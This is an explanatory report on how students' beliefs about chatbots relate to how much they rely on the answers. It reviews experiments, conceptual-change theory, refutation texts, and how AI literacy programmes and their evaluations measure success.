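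The machine and tool videos did not lower people's ratings of language models' mental capacities compared with no video, but both made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than those who watched no video. Stated trust was highest after the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, so people can evidently see more of a mind in a model without trusting its output more.

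### Do the videos change what people accept?

The second experiment, in August 2025, tested reliance. Chen and colleagues assigned 604 new participants to the same four groups and gave each person eight hard factual questions with two possible answers. One asked whether food takes seven or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a reply of about a hundred words from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared.

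Theta's answers were either right or wrong, and either consistent or self-contradictory. Every participant saw two answers of each of the four combinations. One self-contradictory answer stated that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

Participants agreed with Theta 75 per cent of the time, and the videos made no significant difference. The four group averages ranged from 74 per cent after the tool video to 77 per cent after the companion video. The companion video again raised people's ratings of the model's mental capacities, so it changed what they believed about language models without detectably changing how often they agreed with one.

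Participants also could not tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with 71 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer, and they suggest that participants may have started with mistaken ideas that Theta's wrong answers confirmed. They did not record what participants thought before seeing the reply, so some of this agreement may not have been reliance.

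People were much better at noticing contradictions, and here the machine video had an effect.

| Theta's answer | Agreement, all participants | Agreement, machine-video group |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% | 87% |
| Self-contradictory | 62% | 57% |
| All answers | 75% | 75% |

The figures for all participants include the machine group, so its agreement with self-contradictory answers was roughly seven percentage points below that of the other three groups. It agreed with consistent answers at least as often as they did. Applying the signal detection formulas to contradictions instead of errors gives the machine group a sensitivity of about 0.96, against 0.73 for all participants, and almost the same general tendency to agree. The video seems to have helped people respond to a visible fault without making them warier of every answer, which is more useful than the greater scepticism Chen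 and colleagues describe.

It is less clear that this would have made them right more often. In the experiment, self-contradictory answers were as likely as consistent ones to have the correct conclusion, so rejecting contradictions brought no advantage. Outside the experiment, contradictions are probably a better sign of error, but many false answers are consistent, and the machine group accepted consistent answers very readily. The main analysis did not test whether any video improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

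The two experiments also make it hard to attribute the machine video's effect to changed beliefs about minds. It did not significantly change how much mind people attributed to language models, yet it changed how they treated contradictory answers. The companion video did the reverse. Perhaps the machine video changed a belief the researchers did not measure, such as an expectation that generated text can drift from its starting point. If so, a useful lesson would have to teach that expectation directly, not just tell students that a chatbot isn't a person.

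People watched only one video, just before the task, and Theta was far less reliable than the chatbots most people use. Repeated lessons might have more effect, and a machine lesson might have less effect when the chatbot has fewer visible faults.

### Minds, intelligence and magic

Studies that measure existing beliefs have similar results. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults how far they thought ChatGPT was conscious and capable of 20 other mental states. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, and 62 per cent of it was right.

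When the advice disagreed with them, people switched 58 per cent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious did not switch more often (r = −0.10, about 1 per cent of the variation between people), and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive link. Yet they said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general (r = 0.25). A questionnaire alone would have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious leads people to follow its advice, but their choices did not show this.

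People who credited ChatGPT with more ability to reason, remember and plan, however, were considerably more likely to take its advice. This makes sense, because intelligence affects how good advice is, and the capacity for joy or guilt mostly doesn't. So "seeing a chatbot as human-like" covers at least two beliefs with different consequences. A pupil who thinks a chatbot has feelings might not need correcting as far as reliance is concerned, while one who thinks it is brilliant but emotionless might.

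However, the advice barely improved participants' accuracy, which was 62.7 per cent before they saw it and 63.1 per cent afterwards. They changed many answers, but not selectively enough to benefit. Participants who believed more strongly in ChatGPT's intelligence were more willing to accept its answers, but Colombatto and colleagues did not show that they were better at picking out the right ones.

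Knowledge of AI may even reduce people's interest in using it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this in data from several countries and in six further studies of consumers. People in four surveys had expected the opposite. Those who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities. People's views of how capable or ethical AI was did not explain the link.

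This is stronger evidence about knowledge than a self-rating, because literacy here meant how much people objectively knew. But ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI This Study Finds*, a summary for advertising researchers, describes receptivity as interest in having AI complete tasks, which people decide before they see any answer. An enthusiast who uses a chatbot every day might check what it produces, and a reluctant user who asks it one question a month might believe the reply. A lesson that made AI seem less magical could therefore reduce how much students use chatbots without changing how they judge the answers.

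### Literacy and the kind of reliance

How students rely on a chatbot may matter more than how much they do. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American public university and grouped them by how they reported using language models for academic writing. Strategic users (34 per cent) said they used the models deliberately and checked the output. Instrumental users (31 per cent) used them for limited tasks such as rephrasing a sentence, and dialogic users (30 per cent) developed text with them over several rounds. Dependent users, who handed over whole tasks with little checking, made up only 4.5 per cent.

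AI literacy strongly predicted which group a student belonged to. Each extra point on the seven-point literacy scale reduced the odds of being a dependent rather than a strategic user to about a ninth (odds ratio 0.11). Literacy did not predict how much students relied on AI overall once Hossain adjusted for their past experience with AI and how valuable they expected it to be. Without those adjustments, students with higher literacy scores reported relying on AI more. Part of that link probably reflected past use, because the literacy score included questions about how students had already used language models.

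This suggests that teaching AI literacy could make students more careful without stopping them from using chatbots, but the evidence is entirely self-reported. Hossain never tested whether the strategic users caught more errors than the others. One literacy question asked students whether they could detect errors and bias in AI-generated content, and one question used to identify strategic users asked whether they verified facts in AI-generated text. Students who like to think of themselves as careful would probably agree with both. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because there were only 17 dependent users.

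### What correlation leaves open

Experience with a chatbot can change people's beliefs about it, so a correlation between belief and reliance may run from behaviour to belief. In the experiment with Theta, Chen and colleagues varied whether people answered the factual questions before or after rating the model's mental capacities. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who had already worked with Theta rated its cognitive capacities lower than those who hadn't, at 5.41 against 5.83 out of 7. The tool group showed a similar drop, though the effect was not significant across all the video groups. If a survey of regular users found that sceptics rely on chatbots less, the reason might therefore be that bad answers had made them sceptical.

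Some third quality might also produce both accurate beliefs and good judgement. In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, students who enjoyed thinking through programming problems relied on the chatbot more appropriately (r = 0.37). Such students might also read about how language models work. Teaching everyone else the same facts would not give them the habit of thinking a problem through.

Knowledge of the subject is another possible explanation, but feeling knowledgeable is not enough to judge answers well. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) warns that people who know little about a topic tend to overestimate their understanding and may therefore misjudge ChatGPT's answers. In line with this, the French pupils who felt more confident about a topic beforehand were worse at telling high-level replies from low-level ones.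 Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were also worse at this. The confidence finding is based on a quick self-rating rather than a test of what pupils knew, so it doesn't show that knowing more science makes anyone a worse judge.

### How strong is the link?

Beliefs about whether a chatbot has a mind are at best weakly linked to reliance. In the best experiment, changing those beliefs produced no detectable change in overall agreement, and the largest correlation with actual choices was slightly negative. Beliefs about how capable a chatbot is seem to matter more, but the evidence links them to how much advice people take, so a teacher who lowered them might only make students reject more advice, good and bad alike. The only sign that explaining how a chatbot works can improve judgement comes from adults and concerns contradictions, which a careful reader can find without knowing the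 subject.

So better beliefs could still help, particularly beliefs about where errors occur and what they look like, which few of these studies measured. But students would also have to act on those beliefs. The French pupils used suggested questions 84.9 per cent of the time when they judged them good and 75.9 per cent of the time when they judged them poor. They may have used the poor ones because copying a question from the sheet took less effort than thinking of a better one.

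## Can lessons change what students believe about chatbots?

Students who already have a folk model of chatbots may fit a lesson into that model instead of giving the model up. Education researchers have studied this problem in science classes for decades, and their theories point to different lessons for a student who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers. Most of the evidence comes from subjects such as physics and biology, so applying it to chatbots involves some guesswork.

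### Explaining the error away

In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982) distinguish two ways of learning. Students assimilate something new when they deal with it using ideas they already have. They accommodate it when they have to replace or reorganise those ideas, which is harder. The paper gives four conditions that usually have to hold before students will do this:

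- They are dissatisfied with their existing idea.
- They can make sense of the new one.
- The new idea seems plausible, given what else they believe.
- It looks fruitful, meaning that it could lead to new insights or open up new questions.

The researchers interviewed college students who had finished a unit on Einstein's special theory of relativity, along with several physics instructors. According to the theory, time does not pass at the same rate for everyone. One student read a derivation of this result and still said that time "just seems to go on at a certain rate everywhere". She decided that the strange results depended on the choice of viewpoint, much as potential energy depends on where one sets the zero. A tutor on the course accepted that moving rods get shorter, but treated the shortening as a matter of perception. Both found a way to accept the results while keeping an idea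 that the theory contradicts.

Posner and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that someone cannot fit into their existing ideas. An anomaly makes students dissatisfied with an idea only if they understand why the two conflict, think they need to reconcile them, care about consistency and find that their attempts to explain the anomaly away fail. The relativity course included videos of two experiments, but the interviews gave little sign that students had noticed any anomalies.

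A chatbot's wrong answers can fail to change students' minds for the same reasons. A student who thinks of the chatbot as a database can blame a false date on an error in the data. A better demonstration would be to ask about something the class knows well but few people have written about, such as the history of their school. A database with no entry would return nothing, whereas a chatbot may produce a detailed but false account. The class could also ask the same question in several new conversations and compare the answers. The teacher would have to turn off web search for both demonstrations, or students might think the chatbot had found a bad page.

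Posner and colleagues recommend that teachers spend much of their time diagnosing students' errors and the ways they defend old ideas, and that teachers challenge those ideas as a Socratic tutor would. They also recommend using analogies and presenting the same content in words, pictures and equations. They expected change to be gradual, with "many false starts and mistakes", so one demonstration would probably not be enough. They had not yet tested these recommendations.

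### A wrong category, a hidden assumption or loose pieces

Other researchers disagree about what students have to change. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) summarises the psychologist Michelene Chi's view that conceptual change means moving an idea from one branch of a hierarchy of categories to another. For example, beginners tend to think of energy as a substance, whereas physicists think of it as a process. A student who thinks of chatbots as stores of information has made a similar mistake, because a language model generates its answers. Telling this student that chatbots can be out of date or have gaps would not help them see the mistake, since stores of information can have those faults too. On Chi's view, a teacher might first establish the right category with a familiar example, such as a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, and then explain that chatbots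 belong in it.

Stella Vosniadou, who studied children's ideas about astronomy, emphasises what she calls a framework theory, a set of basic assumptions about what kinds of things exist and what causes what. Children find it hard to accept that the Earth orbits the sun partly because they assume that the Earth stays still. The equivalent assumption about chatbots might be that an answer has to exist somewhere before anyone can give it. A student with this assumption could hear that a chatbot predicts the next word and conclude that it looks up the next word. A lesson could challenge this assumption by having the class ask a chatbot for a poem about their own classroom. The poem plainly did not exist before they asked, and the class could then discuss what would stop the chatbot from producing a biography in the same way.

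Andrea diSessa, who studied how people learn physics, argued that beginners often have no coherent theory to replace. In his "knowledge in pieces" account, they have many small intuitions, such as that more effort brings a bigger result, and the situation determines which one they use. A student might therefore think of a database when a chatbot gives a date and of a person when it does a sum. Over a quarter of the undergraduates in the American survey mixed the two ideas similarly. On diSessa's view, a good lesson would have students explain many different answers and work out where each intuition holds. For example, thinking of a search engine is useful when a chatbot has searched the web.

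If diSessa is right, a lesson designed to refute "the database theory" would target a theory that many students have no settled belief in. But working through examples one at a time could leave the underlying mistake in place if Chi or Vosniadou is right. Research on students' ideas about chatbots doesn't resolve this disagreement, partly because students may form a theory only when a researcher asks for one.

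### Old ideas that survive instruction

Even students who have learned the right idea may keep the old one. Shtulman and Valcarcel tested this by asking 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten topics, including astronomy, germs, fractions and evolution. For half of them, the scientific view and the everyday view that children develop give the same verdict, and for the other half they conflict. The astronomy statements included these:

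| | True in science | False in science |
|---|---|---|
| **True in the everyday view** | The moon revolves around the Earth | The sun revolves around the Earth |
| **False in the everyday view** | The Earth revolves around the sun | The sun revolves around the moon |

Averaged over the ten topics, the students judged 84 per cent of the consistent statements correctly, but only 63 per cent of the conflicting ones. They also took longer over the conflicting ones, by 441 milliseconds in the paper's main analysis or about 340 based on its figures for each topic. When the researchers counted only correct answers, the delay was still significant in nine of the ten topics, so even students who gave the scientific answer seemed to need time to set the everyday one aside. If science lessons had erased the everyday view, the students should have found both kinds of statement equally easy.

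They may also have been slow simply because they had learned the conflicting ideas less well. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* raises this objection to a larger 2012 version of the study, in which 150 students took almost half a second longer over conflicting statements. But it reports that the students who knew the science best were especially slow on those statements, the opposite of what the objection would predict.

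Experts show the same pattern. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite an experiment in which biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) caution that a biologist who studies processes inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than other people do.

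Shtulman and Young also tested whether teaching could remove the conflict. They had 138 undergraduates judge statements about life and matter, take a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics, and then judge new statements about both. The tutorial on life addressed the mistaken idea that living things are the ones that move by themselves, using examples such as algae and comets. The gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 to 4 percentage points in the topic students had studied, but did not fall in the other. Students became faster by about the same amount in both topics, so although the tutorial improved their answers, there was no sign that it removed the conflict.

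In *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, Young and Shtulman (2020) gave similar tutorials to 142 children aged 5 to 12. The children's accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the topic they had studied rose by 9.4 percentage points. Those who did better on brain-teasers with a tempting wrong answer, such as "What do cows drink?", improved more. In both experiments, the final test came in the same session as the tutorial, so the gains may not have lasted.

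These results suggest that a student could pass a quiz on language models and still think of a chatbot as a database when skimming its answer. A reminder at that moment might help. In a separate experiment with 100 undergraduates, Shtulman and Young showed some participants scientific images between the statements, such as force diagrams for statements about weight. These participants were more accurate, but no faster, than those who saw everyday photographs or no pictures.

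Students' ideas about chatbots may be easier to change than children's ideas about what is alive. Children develop those ideas over years of watching things move, whereas a teenager may have only recently started to think of a chatbot as something like Google. But daily use could strengthen the belief that a chatbot retrieves answers from a database, because every quick, correct answer to a factual question looks like a successful lookup.

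### Stating the mistake and correcting it

A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct idea. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives the example of a text that states the belief that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, says that this is untrue and explains that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. A version for chatbots might read: "Many people think that a chatbot finds its answers in a store of facts. This is wrong. It builds each answer piece by piece, using patterns it learned from text, so it can give a date that appears in no source."

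One explanation for why such texts might work is that readers have both the wrong idea and the right one in mind at once, so they notice the conflict. The theory behind this explanation assumes that the old idea stays in memory and that learning makes the new one more likely to come to mind. This fits the delays that Shtulman and his colleagues found.

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found that refutation texts improved learning by 0.41 standard deviations relative to other materials. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, analysed 76 studies with 10,265 participants and found a similar advantage of 0.37 over other texts on the same subject. That advantage would put the average reader of a refutation text ahead of about 64 per cent of those who read an ordinary one.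 This is a useful gain for a change that takes very little to make, but most of the two groups' scores would still overlap.

The results also varied widely. Danielson and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between a disadvantage of 0.53 and an advantage of 1.26. They had only four studies of elementary students and nine of secondary students, compared with 52 of college students. The benefit for schoolchildren was statistically significant in scores after reading, but not in improvement from before reading to after.

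It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Schroeder and Kucera describe a 2010 review that found lasting effects and a 2021 review that found evidence on both sides. In the analysis by Danielson and colleagues, the delay before the test made no significant difference to the results.

Danielson and colleagues found no evidence that refutation texts commonly backfire. Teachers might otherwise worry that stating a misconception would plant it in students who had never held it, especially since many students may have no firm idea of how chatbots work. However, refutation texts had no reliable effect on attitudes in the seven studies that measured them, which matters for chatbots because trust is an attitude. The analysis did not cover behaviour, so it cannot show whether readers who change their minds also act differently.

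Refutation texts probably also work better for some misconceptions than others. Danielson and colleagues report that most researchers on conceptual change think deeply rooted ideas need longer and more interactive teaching than a single text. A page of text may be enough to correct the belief that a chatbot has a database of answers, but students who assume that every answer must already exist somewhere may need the poem, the questions about their school and a long argument with the teacher.

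### Children who built their own AI

Another approach is to have children build an AI system so they can see where its behaviour comes from. Ozturk and colleagues describe research by Druga and Ko (2021) in which children trained machine-learning models and used them in coding projects. The children became more sceptical of what devices could do and more inclined to attribute a machine's behaviour to the people who programmed it.

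Van Brummelen and colleagues taught young people how developers program conversational agents, where the agents get their information and how they process what users say. Participants then described changes in their trust, including how predictable and competent they thought the agents were. In related work, Van Brummelen and colleagues found that children's trust shifted most when they learned where an agent gets its information.

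These results suggest that teaching can change children's beliefs about AI and how much they say they trust it, but not that it improves their reliance on it. To test that, researchers would have to give the children answers of known quality before and after the lessons.

They would also need a comparison group, since spending time with a device can itself change people's views of it, as happened with the fictional chatbot Theta. Shtulman and Young's design would suit schools that want to teach every student. Half a class could have a lesson on chatbots while the other half had one on image generators, and both halves could take tests on both topics. Another test several weeks later would show whether any change had lasted.

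What children learn from making an AI system also depends on the system. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa originally relied heavily on functions that programmers had written and on looking facts up. Lessons about an assistant's programmers and sources of information describe such a system accurately. Applied to a language model, the same lessons could encourage students to think that people typed in the answers or that every answer comes from a source. Training a model is closer to how developers make chatbots, and it shows children that the model's behaviour depends on the examples they provide. But training a model to sort pictures of cats and dogs doesn't show a child why a chatbot would make up a book.

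Ozturk and colleagues had students build chatbots that used language models. Their platform let students send one question to two models and compare the answers, or have a separate model check a reply's claims. It also showed the model's confidence in its answer separately from the setting for how certain the chatbot sounded, so that students might notice when the two differed. These tools could produce the kind of anomaly that Posner and colleagues recommend. But clearer instructions stopped the platform's planted errors, so students could easily explain those errors away. All the students took part in the same activities, so the study had no untaught group for comparison.

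### Knowing how it works and knowing where it fails

Even if a lesson convinces every student that a chatbot produces its answer a piece at a time by calculating what is likely to come next, they will know why it can be wrong but not when it will be. A chatbot uses the same process to name the capital of France and to give a stranger's birthday, but the capital is almost certainly right and the birthday may well be invented. Knowing that it predicts the next word therefore gives students no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

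The explanation could still make students more cautious about everything a chatbot tells them, but that would shift their criterion (c) without improving their sensitivity (d'). Some students might also draw false conclusions from the explanation. A student who concludes that a system trained to continue text can't do arithmetic would reject many correct sums from a current chatbot.

Students may also find the correct account harder to adopt because it seems less useful than the database idea. Posner and colleagues argue that a new idea has to seem fruitful as well as true. The database idea is wrong, but students can use it to decide when to be careful (recent events) and when to trust the chatbot (established facts). Students who learn only that a chatbot predicts words get no such guidance, so they have some reason to keep using the old idea for practical decisions.

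The best reply is that teachers can add what is missing by teaching how chatbots typically fail. Haritz and colleagues already count knowledge of these failures as part of understanding an AI system. Knowing more about how chatbots work can also help students predict some of them. Kalai and colleagues explained why models tend to get rare facts that follow no pattern wrong. A student who knows this explanation has a reason to check a minor poet's date of birth but not the spelling of a common word.

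Knowing which kinds of answer tend to be wrong can improve sensitivity even if students never spot an error in a particular answer. For example, a chatbot might get two out of 100 questions about well-known facts wrong, and 40 out of 100 about obscure ones. A student who accepts every answer about well-known facts and rejects every answer about obscure ones would accept 62 per cent of the right answers and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones. This gives a d' of about 2, compared with zero for a student who rejects half of all the answers at random. The first student would reject 60 right answers, but could avoid this by checking the answers about obscure facts instead of rejecting them.

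Such knowledge needs updating, because developers fix some weaknesses and add features such as web search. To use it, students must also recognise what kind of question they have asked. A pupil who has just started learning about fossils may not know which species appear in thousands of books and which in only a few specialist papers. Advice to check obscure facts is therefore hardest to follow in subjects that students know little about, where they are also least able to notice a wrong answer.

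## What do AI literacy programmes teach, and how do they judge their success?

Many schools begin by showing students that AI makes mistakes. Gecker and Bynum (2026), in *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, describe a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and dozens of other countries had misspelled or meaningless names. Bickerstaff, who runs AI for Education, an organisation that trains teachers and students and helps schools write AI policies, recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from over-trusting these tools.

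The map is memorable and quick to make. It may also unsettle students who think of AI as a database, since a database of countries would contain the right names. But students can already see that "Sopth" is not a country, whereas an invented date looks just like a real one. The errors are also in a picture, and a tool that draws a terrible map may still list the countries of Africa correctly. A student who concluded that AI is bad at geography would then reject many correct answers. The demonstration could teach more if the teacher also asked for a written list of African countries and had the class compare it with the map, to show that the error rate depends on the task.

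Charleston's course for middle- and high-school students covers less visible errors. It uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to show that a chatbot can present made-up studies with complete authority. It teaches students to always verify facts from a chatbot, especially for schoolwork, and not to share personal information with one. Always verifying is safe advice, but few people will follow it. A student who asks thirty questions in an evening is unlikely to check thirty answers, and the rule doesn't help the student choose which ones to check.

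Ray Knauer, a Charleston teacher who attended the training, told Gecker and Bynum that he wants neither to scare students away from AI nor to encourage them to run to it. That is a sensible aim for criterion (c), but a class could strike this balance and still not know which AI answers are wrong.

In Utah, training has reached more than 7,000 teachers, almost a third of those in the state's public schools. It starts with how AI works, so that teachers understand bias, made-up answers, ethical concerns and privacy. For younger children, Kristina Yamada of the state's board of education suggests conversations such as "People can lie. A program can lie. A robot can lie". A six-year-old can understand this, but it encourages the mistake the ten-year-old at the museum made in calling ChatGPT a liar.

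### What the frameworks include

As Gecker and Bynum note, nobody has settled on a single definition of AI literacy or a single way to teach it. Lessons about AI are also older than ChatGPT, and *Designing AI Learning Experiences for K-12* (2020) was already a review of tools and curricula for schools ("K-12" is the American term for school from kindergarten to about age 18). In the United States, many of these lessons draw on AI4K12, an initiative that two professional associations set up in 2018. It organises the subject around five "big ideas":

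- Perception: computers perceive the world using sensors.
- Representation and reasoning: AI systems keep representations of the world and use them to reason.
- Learning: computers can learn from data.
- Natural interaction: AI systems need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people.
- Societal impact: AI can affect society for better and for worse.

A student who learned all five ideas would have a good overview of AI, including robots and image recognition as well as chatbots. The third idea helps explain why a chatbot can be wrong about something that rarely appears in its training text. But none of the five covers how to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

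On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) presented a newer AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. It is meant to prepare young people to engage with AI "confidently and responsibly", according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. The framework's four parts cover engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools* counts 19 competences across them. An earlier draft, released in May 2025, drew comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries (OECD and European Commission, 2026). One of the draft's 22 competences was evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces, which is almost a definition of calibrated reliance.

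Many of the others concerned ethics. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website, fairness, privacy, intellectual property, misinformation and environmental sustainability appear throughout the framework rather than as separate topics. Schools have good reasons to teach these things. For example, a student who tells a chatbot about a friend's illness risks the friend's privacy even if the chatbot's medical advice is perfect.

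Programmes also commonly aim to teach students about careers and interest them in AI. DAILy, a course of about 30 hours that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for middle schools, combines technical lessons with ethics and career futures. Experience AI, which the Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind created for students aged about 11 to 14, covers careers in a series of lessons mostly about machine learning. Matt Winters, who leads Utah's work on AI in schools, told Gecker and Bynum that AI literacy is about preparing children for the future and involves much more than telling them not to use AI. A programme can meet these aims without making anyone better at judging a model's answers, so meeting them is not evidence about how students rely on language models.

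### Access in Estonia, bans in New York and Los Angeles

Countries and cities also disagree about whether students should use chatbots while learning about them. Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, began in September 2025 with a plan to give about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 access to chatbots and train about 3,000 teachers. In 2023, Hong Kong's Education Bureau published a module of 10 to 14 hours of lessons for the first three years of secondary school.

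By contrast, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI in September 2026. New York City barred students up to eighth grade (about age 14) from using AI in class and limited older students to a small set of approved tools. The new rule affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the district's total. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release, then softened their position during 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, links the restrictions to rising concern about over-reliance on technology, which is a broader worry than accepting wrong answers.

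Neither district has given up on AI literacy, and students can still use chatbots at home, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. The younger students in New York may therefore learn about chatbots in a classroom where they cannot use one. This rules out some kinds of practice, but a teacher could still print twenty chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, and have the class decide which to believe. One advantage over live use is that the teacher knows in advance which answers are wrong.

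### What individual evaluations found

Some programmes need no computers. *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (2025) covers four modules that a university mathematics professor taught to a primary-school group over four days. The researchers examined whether the lessons improved children's understanding of AI, developed their mathematical skills and interested them. Twenty-five children, 80 per cent of the original group, attended the last module, and 23 of them completed the final test. The exercises included multiple-choice questions on AI terms and Euler–Venn diagrams, which use overlapping circles to show what belongs to which group. Three experts, including the professor, marked the exercises. Such a test can show that children are learning to reason about categories, but judging a chatbot's answer is a very different skill.

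*An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* (Zhang, Lee and Moore, 2024) compared 89 middle-school students, whose usual teachers taught them an AI curriculum during school hours, with 69 who did not take it. Both groups completed the same test before and after. The students who took the curriculum developed a deeper understanding of AI concepts than the others, and more positive attitudes towards AI and its effect on their future careers.

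The comparison group makes this result more convincing, because students often do better on a test the second time just from having seen the questions. It also matters that ordinary teachers gave the lessons, since few schools can bring in a professor. The change in attitudes is a success for a curriculum that aims to bring more kinds of students into AI, but it may do nothing to calibrate students' reliance on language models, since the French pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good replies from poor ones.

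The programme in *ActiveAI* (2024) deals more directly with chatbots. Its developers worked with 12 secondary schools in North America, Asia and Australia, and tested students before and after four of their modules in four schools. One module taught students to identify hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. Overall, scores rose significantly on four of the seven learning objectives. In the hallucination module, students who were not male did better than male students on both tests and improved slightly more. These results are preliminary, and practice with the questions could explain part of any rise. Still, lessons on identifying hallucinations are much closer to calibrated reliance than lessons on sensors. The test may be less close to it if students only had to answer questions about hallucinations, rather than tell false statements from true ones.

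### Large average effects

Reviews that pool such evaluations report large gains. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) combines 57 results from 16 articles and finds an average improvement in AI literacy of 0.89 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.24). If the comparison is with students who had no lessons, the average student who took a course would outscore about 81 per cent of them. *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms* covers 64 studies from 2019 to 2023 and gives almost the same figure, 0.90.

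These effects are more than twice as large as the advantage of refutation texts, which was about 0.4, but this doesn't show that AI courses are better teaching. Researchers compared refutation texts with other texts on the same subject, so both groups had a chance to learn it, whereas the comparison students in the study by Zhang and colleagues had no AI curriculum. Most thirteen-year-olds have never heard of supervised learning, so a class that has just spent a lesson on it will easily outscore one that hasn't.

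The 2026 meta-analysis found no significant differences by publication type, year or school level, and concluded that AI classes have consistently positive effects. Its sixteen articles are too few to support that conclusion, because a real difference between primary and secondary schools could easily go unnoticed.

Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, which peer reviewers had missed. When every review of a subject reaches a favourable conclusion, either the subject is unusually uniform or the reviews share a problem. The audit is another reason not to rely on the exact size of the two averages above, though it does not show that they are wrong.

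### Mostly questionnaires

What the studies measured matters more for calibrated reliance than the size of the average. "AI literacy" can mean a quiz score, a student's opinion of their own skill or a record of what they did, and an average can combine all three.

*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy in students, teachers and the general public, of which 13 relied on self-report and only three tested performance. The review counted scales rather than evaluations, so it would not include a quiz that a team wrote for its own course. But a school looking for a ready-made test in 2024 would mostly have found self-report questionnaires.

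Lintner also examined how well researchers had tested the scales. The questions in each scale generally fitted together well, but few researchers had checked a scale's responsiveness, which is its ability to detect real change in the people who take it, and none had calculated its measurement error. Evaluating a lesson requires knowing both. If a class's average rises from 3.4 to 3.7 on a scale with unknown error, an evaluator can't tell how much of the rise is due to learning.

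Most courses for teachers also rely on attitude surveys and on quizzes before and after the course, according to *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026). The paper cites evidence that people's ratings of their own competence correlate only weakly with what they can demonstrate. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings likewise did not predict how they handled a chatbot in a science task.

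### What a knowledge test can show

Knowledge tests avoid the problem of people overrating themselves because the answers are right or wrong. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes several. One has 20 multiple-choice questions about general AI concepts, logic systems, machine learning and supervised learning. Another has 52 questions on what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it. A student could get full marks on the first test without having to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer. The paper therefore examines whether scores on AI literacy tests predict how well people perform tasks that involve AI.

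Each kind of measure supports a different conclusion:

| Measure | Example | A good result shows | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "I can spot errors in a chatbot's answers" | Students feel capable | Whether they are |
| Knowledge test | "A chatbot can invent a book: true or false?" | Students know the fact | Whether they think of it when they use a chatbot |
| Behavioural measure | Students choose which of ten chatbot references, five real and five invented, to put in an essay | Students can tell these right and wrong answers apart | Whether they would do the same at home a month later |

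Knowledge tests are still useful for finding out why a lesson worked or failed. Suppose a school teaches students that chatbots are less reliable on obscure facts, then measures both their knowledge and their reliance. If neither improves, the students probably didn't learn the lesson and need better teaching. If knowledge improves but reliance doesn't, they have learned the fact but aren't using it, and may need practice or a reminder. If reliance improves but knowledge doesn't, something else must have helped, such as a general warning to a class that had been accepting far too many of the chatbot's answers. The school couldn't tell the first two cases apart by measuring only reliance, and would mistake the second for a success if it measured only knowledge.

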